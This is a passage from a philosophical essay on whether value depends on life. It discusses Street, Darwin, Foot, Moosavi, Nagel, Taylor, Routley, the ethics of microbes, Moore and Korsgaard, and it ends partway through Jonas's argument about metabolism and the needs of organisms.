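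This is plausible as an account of what makes a creature's own life go well, but it is harder to accept when the creature's form of life seems to call for killing.

### Lions and bees

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) asks us to imagine that we had evolved to be more like lions. When male lions take over a pride, they often kill the cubs, and the mothers are soon ready to mate again. If we were like that, men would often feel that the situation demanded killing another man's children, and women wouldn't hold it against them. Street also imagines us with the instincts of social insects, valuing our own survival only when it was useful to the community.

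She claims that if our basic inclinations had been very different, our considered judgements would have differed in roughly corresponding ways. She doesn't think instincts dictate moral beliefs, though, because people can notice an inclination and decide to resist it.

Charles Darwin had already used bees to make a similar point in *The Descent of Man*. He thought any social animal with an intellect like ours would acquire a conscience. Its social instincts would always be present, while an impulse such as hunger passes quickly. If it followed the impulse against those instincts, it would later remember this with dissatisfaction and feel that it ought to have acted differently. But its conscience need not be the same as ours. If people lived exactly as hive bees do, Darwin wrote, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", as worker bees kill the drones, and mothers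 would try to kill their fertile daughters.

The philosopher Henry Sidgwick objected that a "superior bee" would want a milder way of controlling the population. Darwin answered that many human societies had controlled theirs by killing baby girls. His answer shows that intelligent creatures often do no better than bees, but they may still have reason to try. Worker bees get rid of drones when food is about to run short. Bees that could plan ahead might raise fewer drones and so have no need to kill any.

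Another critic, the writer Frances Power Cobbe, complained that Darwin's bees would reverse the principles of social duty. Darwin replied that bees had acquired their instincts for the good of the community. That may explain why the workers kill the drones, but the killing is still bad for the drones, who also belong to the community.

Lions' interests also conflict. A male gets more offspring of his own by killing cubs, which is bad for the cubs and presumably for their mothers, since real lionesses often fight to protect them. Nagel can say that all these goods and harms are real without saying that the killing is good.

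If the lions could reason, then on a subjectivist view the males might be right to think they should kill the cubs, provided that this judgement survived reflection on everything else they valued. Nagel could say they were making a mistake, because they would know from their own lives what pain and fear are like, and could see, as he thinks we can, that these are bad whoever feels them. Street would reply that reflection always tests some value judgements against others, so creatures who started from lions' values might never reach Nagel's conclusion.

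This reply causes trouble for Nagel because he later held that a reason applies only to creatures that have some way to recognise it. If nothing in the lions' outlook could lead them to see the cubs' pain as a reason, he would have to say the pain was bad but gave the lions no reason to stop.

Even if reasoning lions were right to kill cubs, it wouldn't follow that people may do anything similar. If what is good depends on the form of life, how lions live is poor evidence of how we should live. And if some reasons are agent-relative, we can recognise what is good for a male lion without knowing whether we should help him.

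His view is most plausible if a creature's form of life determines what harms it, but any creature that can reason can see that harming others counts against an action. Solitude might be miserable for a person with the instincts of an ant and pleasant for an intelligent octopus, but each could understand that it had a reason not to make the other miserable.

### Foot's comparison with an oak

Philippa Foot, a British philosopher, makes a stronger claim in *Natural Goodness* (2001). She argues that moral virtue is itself a way of being a sound member of our kind. An oak needs deep roots because it is a heavy tree, and she thinks justice and kindness are good in a human being in the same sense as deep roots are good in an oak. Her argument goes roughly as follows:

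1. Each kind of living thing has a characteristic way of life, which we describe in what Thompson calls natural-historical judgements, such as "Oaks have deep roots."
2. Some of the features we describe play a part in that life. Roots keep the oak upright, and a peacock's bright tail attracts mates. Foot supposes that the blue patch on a blue tit's head does nothing comparable.
3. An individual that lacks a feature its kind needs is defective in that respect, whatever anyone else wants from it.
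4. We can judge what animals do in the same way, including what they do for each other. A wolf that eats with the pack but doesn't join the hunt is defective.
5. Human beings also have a characteristic way of life. It includes many goods besides survival and reproduction, and people pursue these by reasoning about what to do. They also depend on each other, for example to keep promises.
6. A person who sees no reason to keep promises therefore has a defect of the will, much as someone may have a defect of sight or memory.

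The argument doesn't require that virtue always benefit the virtuous person. Geach compared people's need for virtues to bees' need for stings. A bee may die by using its sting, and a person may die by being brave, but bees still need stings and people still need courage.

Foot's steps show at most what makes something a good oak or a good wolf. Sumner argued that this may not be what is good *for* it. That matters less here than it did with the bacterium, because calling someone a good person is already the same kind of judgement as calling something a good oak. It matters more that Foot was probably wrong about the blue tit. In 1998, biologists reported that the patch reflects ultraviolet light, which blue tits can see, and that females prefer males with brighter patches. So science can show that we have misjudged which features play a part in an animal's life.

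### What if biology favours cruelty?

Moosavi, in *Neo-Aristotelian Naturalism and the Evolutionary Objection*, reduces the argument to two premises: that the standards by which we judge oaks and wolves belong to the natural world, and that moral standards are standards of the same kind, applied to human beings. She points out that the two are difficult to defend together. If a good feature is one that helps organisms survive and reproduce, the standards are clearly natural but may not be moral.

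Critics of Foot give several examples. Chrisoula Andreou notes that sociobiologists claim to have found ways in which killing infants of one sex might help mothers survive and reproduce. Elijah Millgram cites research suggesting that people value dominance too highly for any kind of justice. Scott Woodcock argues that groups of altruists keep out free-riders best when they are prejudiced against outsiders.

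Other researchers dispute some of these findings, but Foot's defenders mostly don't rely on those objections, because better research might be no more encouraging. They argue instead that such findings are the wrong kind of evidence. In *The Representation of Life*, Thompson appeals to the traditional distinction between ignorance of facts and ignorance of moral principles. A nurse who poisons a patient because someone mislabelled the bottle has an excuse, but a nurse who didn't know it was wrong to poison patients has none. If basic moral principles were scientific discoveries, it would be hard to explain why the second nurse has no excuse.

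Lott points out that Thompson's natural-historical judgements are compatible with Darwinian theory, because they describe how kinds of organism live, while Darwin explained how those kinds came to exist. This leaves open how to describe human life, if not by studying what has helped people reproduce. Moosavi reports Lott's answer that human beings characteristically live by practical reason, so describing human life well requires knowing which actions are justified. That takes practical wisdom rather than biology. On this view, killing infants isn't part of a sound human life even if it has helped some people leave more descendants.

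Moosavi accepts that this makes the standards moral, but asks why we should still call them natural, since standards of good reasoning aren't more obviously part of nature than moral standards are. This is a serious problem, because on Lott's account we must already know that cruelty is unjustified before we can call it a defect in a human being, so the comparison with oaks can't explain why it is one. Foot's followers can reply that they never meant to derive morality from biology, only to show that moral judgements have the same structure as judgements about oaks. That more modest claim gives much less help to anyone who doubts that cruelty is wrong.

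Moosavi thinks neo-Aristotelian naturalists need to show that moral standards are continuous with standards we can't do without when we study other organisms, and that scientific evidence is relevant to whether they are. *From Biological Functions to Natural Goodness* (2019) draws on the organisational account for support. That account is based on what keeps an organism going, so a trait doesn't count as good simply because it spread. This helps with roots and hearts but less with justice, since bullying other people can also help someone stay alive.

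### What if there is no single human form?

Members of a species also differ from each other. In 1942 the biologist E. J. Slijper described a goat born without forelegs that learned to hop on its hind legs. As it grew, it developed larger hind legs, a curved spine and an unusually thick neck. It lived for a year, then died in an accident unrelated to its condition.

Moosavi's *Natural Goodness without Natural History* (2020) uses this goat, which she calls Hopper, as a counterexample to Foot's account. On that account, Hopper was defective because goats have four legs. Moosavi doubts this, since Hopper managed perfectly well. The account also counts Hopper's curved spine as a defect, although the curve helped the goat stay upright.

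Foot's followers could say that there are two forms of goat, as they already need to say something like this about bees, whose workers and drones live differently. But workers and drones appear in every generation, and there was only one Hopper. Foot and Thompson need a recurring pattern to distinguish how a kind lives from a lucky accident. If a hunter spares a tiger because its facial markings remind him of his mother, the markings save its life, but they aren't good in a tiger in the way sharp eyesight is.

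Moosavi tries to draw this distinction by looking at one animal at a time. Roughly, a feature is good in an organism if the organism's other good features tend to produce it and it tends to produce some further good. The features must do this reliably across a range of circumstances, or adjust when circumstances change. A tiger's eyes have a reflective layer that helps it see in the dark, which helps it catch prey on many different nights. Nothing in the tiger tends to produce a face like the hunter's mother's, so that resemblance doesn't count as good in the tiger. Hopper's spine and hind legs were suited to hopping, so having two legs was good in Hopper. An ordinary goat that has just lost two legs is defective because its body is still suited to walking on four.

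Moosavi also applies this to people, such as a man who has been deaf from birth, is happy, and enjoys having a signed language as his first language. Foot seems committed to saying that his deafness is a defect because human beings can hear. On Moosavi's account, his deafness need not be a defect if his body and social life fit together without depending on hearing.

This view seems better than Foot's view of Hopper and deafness, but it makes the virtues harder to explain. Moosavi accepts that if a tiger lacked *every* part of the eye that specifically contributes to night vision, its inability to see at night would not be a defect. By the same reasoning, if nothing in a man tended to make him sympathetic, his lack of sympathy would not be a defect, yet Foot's theory was meant to explain what is wrong with such people.

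Moosavi could reply that her account assumes we already know some of what is good in an individual's life, and that even a callous man may need other people. But he could need their help without needing to care about them. Starting assumptions matter a great deal here. Ho (2017), in *A Defense of Egoism*, starts from survival alone and concludes that an action is morally right only if it serves one's own interests.

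### Why should a reasoner follow its kind?

Someone could accept every step of Foot's argument and still ask, like McDowell's wolf, why she should care about being a defective member of her kind.

Thompson replies that the ability to ask such questions is itself part of human nature. A cat that can't see a tomato turn red as it ripens has normal eyesight for a cat, but a person who can't see it has defective eyesight. Foot thinks we should judge practical reason in the same way, by the standards of the species. If sound human reasoning gives weight to justice, then someone who sees no reason to be just is reasoning badly.

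But the shopper can check whether the tomato is ripe by biting it. Someone who doubts that justice matters has no similar test, and can still ask why we should trust the human way of reasoning over any other. Thompson could answer that every reasoner is some kind of creature, so no way of reasoning is neutral. But he also suggests that other kinds of reasoning animal would have "different standards of defect". If so, lions who saw no reason to spare another male's cubs might be reasoning well by the standards of their kind.

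Nagel wants to avoid this conclusion. He thinks we have a capacity for judgement that allows us to "transcend the imperatives of biology", and that we use it when we ask whether revenge is ever justified or is just a natural motive, or how much the interests of strangers and other species should count. We have this capacity because of the kind of creature we are, but we can use it to make judgements that are not about our kind.

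Foot doesn't have to approve of every natural motive either. She could say that people live better without revenge, so she and Nagel might both condemn it, but for different reasons. Foot would appeal to what people need to live well as human beings, while Nagel could appeal directly to the suffering that revenge causes.

This difference would matter if a stronger version of Woodcock's claim were true, namely that human communities can hold together only by despising outsiders. Foot would then have to either count contempt for outsiders as a virtue or say that people who live like this aren't living well. The second answer is more attractive, but it seems to rely on the thought that outsiders deserve better, which isn't a claim about what human communities need.

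Nagel can simply say that the outsiders' suffering counts against the contempt, even if our communities depend on that contempt. So he can allow that a species might be unable to live its characteristic life without doing wrong, which Foot's view seems to rule out.

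## Whether the good of non-conscious life gives anyone a reason to act

Nagel can say that an outsider's suffering counts against mistreating them, because he thinks suffering is bad whoever feels it. But a tree presumably doesn't suffer, so someone could agree that drought is bad for the tree and still see no reason to water it. Whether an organism has a good is therefore a separate question from whether its good gives anyone a reason to act.

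Nagel leaves open whether the good of non-conscious life gives anyone a reason to act. He says only that it "seems too simple" to think that reasons come from conscious lives alone. He supports this with an example from Scanlon, who thinks it would be callous to cut down a great old tree just for the fun of trying out a new chainsaw.

### What is wrong with felling the tree?

Most people would agree with Scanlon, but their reasons might differ. The tree loses its life, the person with the chainsaw shows a bad attitude, and other people lose something they enjoyed. Changing the example helps to separate these reasons.

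Suppose someone tries out the saw on a scrubby young birch instead. The birch loses most of the life it could have had, while the great old tree has already lived most of its life. If the loss to the tree were all that mattered, cutting down the birch would be at least as bad as cutting down the old tree, but most people would think it much less bad. So the old tree's age and grandeur seem to explain much of our reaction.

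We also value age and grandeur in things that have no good of their own. When someone asked on the website AskPhilosophers about felling a thousand-year-old tree, Westphal (2017) answered that slashing a Rembrandt is wrong even though the painting isn't conscious. Nothing is good or bad for a painting, so destroying something can be wrong without being bad for it.

"Callous" describes the person, and Scanlon's moral theory leaves room for faults that wrong nobody. He says the theory covers only part of morality, "what we owe to each other", and leaves out faults such as not caring about developing one's talents. Felling the tree could be another such fault. But a man who tries his saw on a plastic tree isn't callous, so if he is callous towards the real one, there must be something about it that he should have cared about, perhaps its good, its beauty or its age.

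Immanuel Kant objected to wantonly destroying beautiful things in nature, including crystals as well as plants, because he thought it weakens a disposition that helps us to be moral. In *Duties Regarding Nature*, Svoboda develops a Kantian view on which we have no duties *to* trees but have robust duties about how we treat them. He also thinks we have excellent moral reason to promote their flourishing, whether or not this serves human interests.

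### Goodpaster and Taylor

Biocentrists think we should care about a tree's own good. Kenneth Goodpaster introduced much of the vocabulary for this debate in "On Being Morally Considerable" (1978). He distinguished moral considerability, which is whether a thing counts at all in its own right, from moral significance, which is how much it counts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry "The Grounds of Moral Status", some philosophers now use "moral considerability" for something that comes in degrees, but in Goodpaster's sense a thing either has it or doesn't.

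Paul Taylor built a fuller theory, which he outlined in *The Ethics of Respect for Nature* (1981) and developed in his 1986 book. Combining his argument with Goodpaster's gives roughly this:

1. Every organism has a good of its own, because it is a "teleological centre of life", an individual that pursues its own good in its own way.
2. We can therefore consider an organism for its own sake, by asking what would benefit or harm it.
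3. It would be arbitrary to refuse to consider an organism just because it feels nothing, so every organism is morally considerable.
4. No organism is inherently superior to any other, so all have equal inherent worth.

Goodpaster argued only that living things deserve moral consideration, and set aside how much each one counts. Feinberg would have rejected the argument at the start, because he thought plants have no interests. Someone who thinks they do can easily accept that we are *able* to consider those interests, since a gardener can water a fern for the fern's sake. But even Taylor said that one can consistently accept that a plant has a good and deny any duty to protect it. Goodpaster's argument therefore depends on whether it is arbitrary to exclude organisms that feel nothing.

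Sentientists say that limiting moral concern to sentient beings isn't arbitrary, because nothing matters to a plant. They ask why we should care what happens to a plant if the plant doesn't. The teaching notes *Paul Taylor's "Respect for Nature" (i.e., Living Beings)* answer that carving a drive-through tunnel in a sequoia harms the tree without hurting it. This is a good reply to someone who thinks that harm requires feeling. But a sentientist can accept that the tunnel harms the tree and still ask why harm that isn't felt matters.

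Goodpaster tried to answer this by appealing to evolution. The ability to feel pain helps animals avoid threats to their lives, and he took this to suggest that feeling serves something more important. But a capacity can matter for reasons other than the one it evolved for. Hearing presumably evolved because it helped animals detect things like predators, but that doesn't make music valuable only as a means to safety. Also, if healthy functioning were more important than feeling, a patient who had permanently lost consciousness but whose heart and gut still worked well would have most of what matters. Few people believe that, though a biocentrist could say that the patient still has some of what matters.

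Taylor relied mainly on a general view of nature, which he called the biocentric outlook, rather than on any single argument. *Respect for Nature*, Abplanalp's (2013) review of Taylor's book, lists the outlook's four beliefs: human beings belong to the community of life on the same terms as other organisms, all species depend on one another, each organism pursues its own good, and human beings aren't inherently superior. Taylor thought anyone who accepts this outlook will find it appropriate to respect every living thing. He admitted he couldn't prove the outlook, but argued that a rational and well-informed person would accept it because it is comprehensive, coherent, clear and consistent with science.

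Abplanalp thinks this is probably the weakest part of the argument, because other moral theories, such as utilitarianism, might pass the same tests. Someone could also accept the biological parts of the outlook without feeling any respect for plants. We depend on plankton for much of our oxygen, but that is a reason to protect plankton for our own sake. Taylor's followers also stress that we are related to all other organisms, but these include tapeworms, and being related to tapeworms doesn't seem to give us a reason to respect them.

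Louis Lombardi objected to Taylor's claim that all living things have equal worth. He accepted that plants have inherent worth but argued that creatures with a wider range of capacities have more of it. In *Are Humans Superior to Animals and Plants?*, Taylor replied that Lombardi had given no good reason to believe this. He also pointed out that a creature with few capacities can still fully realise its good, but Lombardi could answer that a creature with more capacities has more to lose.

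Another critic, Gene Spitler, objected that on Taylor's view killing a wildflower is as bad as killing a person. Taylor accepted that the two are equally wrong in themselves, other things being equal, but his theory includes rules for resolving conflicts. One rule allows self-defence, and another gives basic interests, such as staying alive, more weight than non-basic ones, whatever the species. The second rule condemns felling a tree for fun, but it also seems to condemn digging up a dandelion to tidy a lawn. Taylor made exceptions for some projects that people value highly, such as building a museum, provided they do as little harm as possible, but tidying a lawn does not seem to qualify.

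### The last man

In 1973, the philosopher Richard Routley (later Richard Sylvan) offered a different kind of argument. He imagined the last human being spending his remaining time destroying every living thing he can, painlessly if possible. Routley thought this was plainly wrong, and concluded that we need a new ethic, because traditional Western ethics lets people do as they like if they don't harm other people or themselves.

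Routley and Routley, in *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism*, object to defining right and wrong as concerning only how we treat human beings, which would mean that the last man can't do wrong. We already understand words like "moral" and "value", and we don't ordinarily restrict them to human beings, so anyone who does needs to argue for it.

If the last man acts wrongly, an act can be wrong without depriving other people of anything. This rules out one explanation of what is wrong with felling the old tree. But as Lamb recognises in *The Last Man*, we also need to ask what the example doesn't show. Routley's version shows little about plants, because the last man also kills animals, and even a painless death deprives an animal of the life it would have enjoyed. In The Ethics Centre's *Thought experiment the last man on earth*, he kills microbes as well, which makes it even harder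 to tell which deaths we object to.

It would be better to suppose that only plants are left and that the planet will soon become uninhabitable, so that no creature with feelings could ever evolve there. Attfield (2008), in *The Ethics of the Environment*, describes a simpler version in which the last man chops down a tree for no good reason. Many people would still object, though probably less strongly than to the slaughter of every animal.

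Even this version doesn't explain why he is wrong. The philosophers John Passmore and Thomas Hill suggested that he falls short of a human ideal. According to Attfield, others have replied that something must make it wrong to behave like a vandal. That seems right, but that something needn't be the tree's good. In *The Value of Nonhuman Nature*, Altshuler tries to explain our reactions without assuming that anything in nature obligates us.

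In 1982, Donald Scherer compared two imaginary planets, Lifeless and Flora. He thought there would be nothing intrinsically wrong with destroying Lifeless, but that most people would object to destroying Flora, which has organisms that photosynthesise and repair themselves. Vandalism alone doesn't explain the difference, because a vandal could blow up either planet. But we probably imagine Flora as green and beautiful, which may be part of why people object. If its only life were a thin film of slime, and Lifeless had spectacular canyons, some people might prefer to save Lifeless.

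Now suppose the last man destroys nothing, but walks past a tree that will die unless he waters it. Few people would blame him, even if the water were close by. If the tree's good gave everyone a reason to promote it, he would have a reason to stop and water it. A biocentrist could say that the reason is too weak to create a duty, or that we must avoid harming trees but needn't help them. Still, the example suggests that we object more to destructiveness than to the tree's loss.

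### Washing your hands

Bacteria are a better test of whether having a good is enough to give us reasons to act, because nobody admires an individual bacterium for its age or grandeur. Wienhues (2022) points out in *Looking through the microscope* that biocentrists usually include microbes in their theories but seldom discuss them at length.

Biocentrists often justify killing dangerous organisms as self-defence. Taylor added that people must take reasonable care to avoid such conflicts. For example, killing a polar bear that attacks you is harder to justify if you travelled to the North Pole to pet it. Wienhues doubts that this reasoning works well for bacteria. Nobody can avoid bacteria the way most people can avoid bears, and the obvious precaution, washing your hands, already harms the bacteria.

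Antibiotics also kill harmless and useful bacteria in the gut. Nobody would accept a way of stopping a mugger if it also killed everyone else in the street. But taking antibiotics for a serious infection is clearly permissible, so the harmless bacteria must either count for far less than human bystanders or count in some other way.

The astrobiologist Charles Cockell, who has proposed an ethic centred on microbes, thinks that trying to protect each one would be absurd, because we couldn't even sit in a chair. He attributes value to their communities and species instead. Wienhues replies that even if we can't avoid harming microbes, this doesn't show that individual microbes don't matter. That is correct, but if a bacterium's good never makes a difference to what we should do, saying that it gives us a reason seems to add nothing.

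How much could a single bacterium count? The main proposals differ over whether large numbers would make a difference.

| Proposal | Could enough bacteria outweigh a person? |
|---|---|
| A bacterium has the same worth as a person | Yes: two would be enough, if worth adds up |
| Its worth is very small | Yes, if worth adds up and there are enough of them |
| Its worth is infinitesimal | No |
| Its worth can't be compared with a person's | The question has no answer |
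| It gives reasons only to some people | There is no common total to compare |

Of these claims, equal worth is the hardest to believe. Wienhues notes that if a bacterium counted as much as an elephant, environmental ethics might turn into an ethics of microbes. Taylor could reply that he never proposed adding up worth, because his theory is about duties to individuals. But then we would need a serious reason to wash our hands, because we would have a duty to each bacterium on them not to harm it.

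Giving each bacterium a very small worth doesn't solve the problem of numbers. Suppose a bacterium has a trillionth of a person's worth. Ron Sender and colleagues estimated in 2016 that a typical man's body contains about 38 trillion bacteria, so together they would have 38 times his worth. If the fraction were smaller, it would take more bacteria to equal a person's worth.

Attfield suggested in 2011, in a passage that Wienhues quotes, that a bacterium's significance might be "almost infinitesimal", so that even huge numbers of bacteria wouldn't outweigh creatures with feelings. In mathematics, a positive infinitesimal is smaller than every ordinary positive fraction, so no finite number of them adds up to 1. But an "almost" infinitesimal quantity is still an ordinary quantity, and enough of them will add up to any finite total.

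John Nolt examined this suggestion in 2017. He found it implausible that one living thing's welfare could be infinitely greater than another's, though he agreed that a bacterium's welfare is minuscule. He thought it most plausible that biological welfare and felt welfare have no common measure. In that case, no number of bacteria would have more welfare than a healthy person, but some very large number wouldn't have less either. This avoids the conclusion that the welfare of our gut bacteria outweighs our own, but leaves open what we should do when the two conflict.

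Wienhues also thinks that the worth of different forms of life is incommensurable, meaning that it is neither equal nor rankable. On her view, we should consider the interests at stake and our relationship to the organism. A wolf's complex mind, for example, gives us reasons to treat it differently from bacteria. This is sensible, but if such facts settle what we should do, saying that wolves and bacteria have incommensurable worth adds little. She partly anticipates this, remarking that her approach raises the question of whether we should think in terms of moral significance at all.

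Antibiotics make it hard to tell whether a bacterium's good gives us a very weak reason to act, because saving a person would outweigh any such reason. We need a case where no other reason favors either choice. Suppose you must pour a kettle of boiling water onto one of two equally convenient paving stones, one bare and the other covered by a film of bacteria that nobody will ever notice. If the bacteria's good gives you any reason at all, you should choose the bare stone.

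Wienhues suggests that a person with humility towards nature would avoid harming microbes when there is a simple alternative, so such a person would presumably choose the bare stone. Most people would probably see no reason to prefer either. More might hesitate if the stone had moss on it, perhaps only because moss is visible. Wienhues warns that our moral intuitions may be unreliable about things too small to see, and thinks we should include microbes when in doubt. But if visibility affects our reactions this much, we should also be less confident that our reaction to a felled tree is a response to the tree's good.

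### Valuing microbes for what they do

Recent work on the ethics of microbes relies less on the good of individual cells. Bossert and Höll (2025), in *On the values of microbes*, focus on instrumental value and on relational value, which depends on people's relationships with microbes. They discuss microbes' usefulness, their role in supporting life, and their scientific, spiritual and aesthetic value. Their examples include art that people make together with microorganisms. They propose such values as a basis for a distinct microbial ethics.

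In *Towards a taxonomy of microbial value*, Battersby (2026) argues that biodiversity policy is biased towards organisms large enough to see. She draws on the philosopher Barbara Muraca's distinction between relationships that help make something what it is, such as ours with gut microbes that affect how we think, and roles that something else could perhaps fill. Battersby adds a category for irreplaceable contributions to a continuing process, such as the part coral polyps play in building a reef. She suggests including the health of microbial communities in environmental monitoring.

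These are good reasons to protect many microbes, and a sentientist could accept most of them. But they mainly concern what microbes do for other organisms, people or larger systems. They give little reason to spare a bacterium that benefits nothing else, even though it would have a good in Nagel's sense just as much as a useful bacterium would.

### Reasons that only some people have

The good of a bacterium or a plant might also give reasons to a few people without giving any to everyone else. Nagel calls such reasons agent-relative, as opposed to agent-neutral. A microbiologist who has promised to keep a culture alive has a reason to feed it, and a gardener who has grown attached to a fern has a reason to water it.

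This fits ordinary life better than a universal duty to bacteria. But someone who loves a vintage car, or has promised to look after it, has a similar reason to protect it from rust. The promise or affection seems to provide the reason, while facts about the fern or the car only determine what counts as looking after it. To show that the fern's good matters in itself, we would need to explain why the gardener's attachment is a response to something the car lacks.

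Agent-relative reasons usually belong at least to the one whose good is at stake. But a bacterium can't have reasons, so its good gives a reason to act only if it gives one to someone else.

Nagel could accept that a bacterium has a good that gives nobody a reason to act, since he thinks the dinosaurs' pain was bad even when nobody had a reason to relieve it. But we can call pain bad because of how it feels, whether or not anyone can act on it. With the bacterium, we can point only to how well it functions. If that gives nobody a reason to do anything, calling it good seems to mean only that the bacterium is working as bacteria do.

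## Whether anything could have value without life

If a bacterium's good is only its functioning as bacteria do, value may have begun well after life did. In that case, life would not be sufficient for value, but it could still be necessary. A counterexample to its necessity would be something lifeless that has value apart from anything it does for living things. Philosophers have suggested landscapes that nobody sees, grains of salt, and minds without living bodies.

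### Moore's two worlds

Henry Sidgwick thought that nothing is good apart from its relation to human beings, or at least to "some consciousness or feeling". He wrote that no one would consider it rational to produce beauty in nature that nobody could ever see. G. E. Moore replied in *Hedonism*, the third chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), that he did consider it rational. He asked readers to imagine two worlds that no human being could ever see, one combining mountains, rivers, trees, sunsets and whatever else we most admire, and the other "simply one heap of filth". Moore thought it was still better for the beautiful world to exist. He added that if we could achieve nothing better, we would have a positive duty to make the world more beautiful.

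He admitted that we will almost certainly never face this choice, and that in practice we should put greater goods before unseen beauty. He also agreed that the beautiful world would be better still with people there to enjoy it. His argument needed only the claim that its beauty has some value by itself.

Moore's worlds aren't quite lifeless, because the beautiful world contains trees and the filth in the ugly one is probably full of bacteria. He and Sidgwick were arguing about whether value requires a mind, not whether it requires life. To test whether it requires life, we would need to remove the trees and replace the filth with grey slag. Many people would probably still prefer the world with mountains.

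That preference is weak evidence, though, because we have to picture the worlds to compare them, which makes us the spectators Moore wanted to exclude. We may also prefer the beautiful world because it would be good to look at. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore’s Moral Philosophy*, he defined the beautiful as that which it is good in itself to contemplate with admiration. We can accept that definition and still doubt that a beautiful world's existence does any good if nobody ever looks at it, just as we can doubt the value of a delicious meal that nobody will ever eat.

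Moore came to doubt this view. Later in the same book he said that beauty on its own has little value and perhaps none. In *Ethics* (1912) he held that everything intrinsically good involves some state of consciousness, which implies that the unseen mountains have no value.

He could say this and still think real beauty matters, because he held that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts. Suppose admiring an imaginary mountain is worth 5 and a mountain nobody sees is worth 0. Admiring a real mountain might be worth 8. The extra 3 belongs to the combination of the mountain and the person admiring it, so the mountain contributes nothing until someone admires it.

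Moore used the same principle against Sidgwick, who had argued that a world without pleasure would contain nothing good, and so pleasure must be the only good. Moore replied that even if nothing can be good without pleasure, other things, such as love, might add to the value once pleasure is present. Similarly, life could be necessary for value without being what is valuable, just as oxygen is necessary for a fire without being the fuel.

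Moore later held that consciousness is a part of every good thing, but he still rejected the subjectivist view that our attitudes make things good. In *Intrinsic Value*, a chapter of *Ethics*, he argued that we can never show that a thing is intrinsically good just by showing that someone likes it, wants it or thinks well of it.

### Korsgaard's argument that someone must come first

Korsgaard (2025), in *Selections from The Natural History of the Good*, writes that "all value came into existence with life". Her argument, which she first published in 2014, concerns what explains what. Friendship might be good for people because it is good in itself, or it might be good because it is good for people. Moore took the first view. He thought that "good for her" could mean only that something is good and she has it, or that her having it is a good state of affairs. Korsgaard thinks neither reading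 works:

1. Suppose "good for you" means that something is good and you have it. Then we need to know what "having" it is.
2. It can't be owning or controlling it, because you don't own or control a pleasant experience or a true friendship. Nor do these exist on their own, like houses waiting for a buyer.
3. A carrot is good for a rabbit because it meets a rabbit's nutritional needs. If carrots were simply good, a cat would benefit from having one too.
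4. Suppose instead that "good for you" means that your having the thing is a good state of affairs. If we ask why it is good that you have friends, the natural answer is that friends are good for you. But that is what we were trying to explain.
5. So we can't start with goodness and use it to explain what it is for a good to be someone's. Things are good only because they stand in a certain relation to someone, and beings who can have a good must come first.

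She compares this with Aristotle's remark that a dead hand is a hand in name only, because it can't grip or gesture. A hand has to be attached to an arm and a nervous system to be a hand at all, so it can't first be a hand and then come to belong to someone.

Moore has a fair answer to the third step. He could say that being well nourished is what is good, and that carrots nourish rabbits but not cats. He could also say that friendship is good wherever it occurs, but that solitary animals like tortoises can't have friends. Korsgaard thinks this just admits that friendship doesn't answer to anything in a tortoise's nature. (She mentions in a footnote that a captive tortoise called Mzee did befriend an orphaned baby hippopotamus.)

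Moore also has a better account of "having" than ownership. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he and his contemporaries often took "good for a person" to mean just good and located in that person's life. A pleasure is located in your life if you feel it. But Moore's view of punishment is a problem for this account. He thought that vice and suffering in the same life form a whole that is good as a whole, which is why wicked people should be punished. So a criminal's deserved suffering completes something good and is located in his life, but it hardly seems good *for* him. Korsgaard therefore seems right that being good for someone is more than being good and located in that person's life.

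Korsgaard's last step goes further than this. Even if we can't explain "good for someone" by starting with "good", there could be two kinds of goodness, one that always belongs to someone and one that doesn't. Moore's beautiful world would have the second kind. *The Concept of Intrinsic Goodness* (Tucker 2017) defends Moore's notion as the fundamental one against several critics, including Korsgaard. Korsgaard would ask why the beautiful world is good if it isn't good for anyone, and Moore would say we simply see that it is. That is a weak answer, but Nagel also thinks some truths about value need no further ground.

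Her argument is also about having a good rather than being alive. By "someone" she means, at least primarily, a human being or an animal. If only humans and animals count, value began with animals, long after life did. And if a ghost or a machine could be someone, there could be value without life. To conclude that value requires life, she has to add that only living things can have a good.

### Happy worlds and miserable ones

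If everything good is good for someone, it is hard to explain why a happy world is better than a miserable one with none of the same people. In Korsgaard's example, everyone in one world has enough to eat, and the governments are democratic. The other world is overcrowded, and its people fight over food and live under tyrants. Nobody lives in both worlds, so neither is better or worse for anyone than the other.

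Korsgaard accepts that we can't rank the two worlds just by comparing them, but we can ask which one we would create. She thinks that a creator of beings with feelings would owe it to them to make their world as good for them as possible. The happy world is therefore better for "whoever gets created". The phrase identifies people by their relationship to the creator, not by their genes, much as parents can have duties to their future children without knowing who those children will be. So the happy world is better because it is the right one to choose, not the other way round. This argument doesn't support destroying the miserable world to make room for the happy one, since that would cut short the lives of the people who already exist and benefit none of them.

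Defenders of impersonal value, meaning value that isn't value for anyone in particular, can reply that this gets the explanation backwards. Suppose astronomers discover that the inhabitants of a distant planet all lived in agony and died out long ago. We would surely prefer to have learned that different, happy creatures had lived there. Nobody is choosing between the two histories, yet it seems natural to say that the second would have been better. Korsgaard thinks that a person who says what should have happened can only mean what they would have done if it had been up to them. That is a possible reading, but most of us would think we had a reason to choose the second history, namely that it is better.

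A choice between a happy world and an empty one is harder for Korsgaard. A creator who makes nothing fails nobody, because the creator owed nobody anything. So she can explain why it would be wrong to create a miserable world, but not why a happy world would be better than no world. Some people will find this hard to accept. Others already think that we have no duty to create happy people, even if we have a duty not to create miserable ones.

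Her test also implies that neither of Moore's worlds is better once we remove all life from them, because their creator would have no inhabitants to owe duties to. Moore could reply that anyone forced to choose would probably still pick the mountains, but people's liking for mountains is enough to explain that choice. Moore also gave up the example later, so it poses little threat to the necessity claim.

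### Metabolism and the indestructible robot

One positive argument for the necessity claim starts from the fact that living things have needs. The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas, in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), compared an organism with a stone. A stone can last a million years without doing anything, and it stays the same stone by keeping the same matter. An organism has to keep replacing its matter by feeding, breathing and getting rid of waste. If this metabolism stops for good, the organism dies, so some things help it go on existing and others threaten it. Jonas thought that even the simplest organism is in some way concerned with its own continuation, whereas nothing is at stake for the stone.

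Heylighen takes a similar view and gives the example of a drought. A thirsty animal will travel a long way to find water, and a plant will send its roots deeper, but a river that dries up does nothing to refill itself. He calls an organism's existence precarious, because the organism has to keep working to maintain it and can easily fail.

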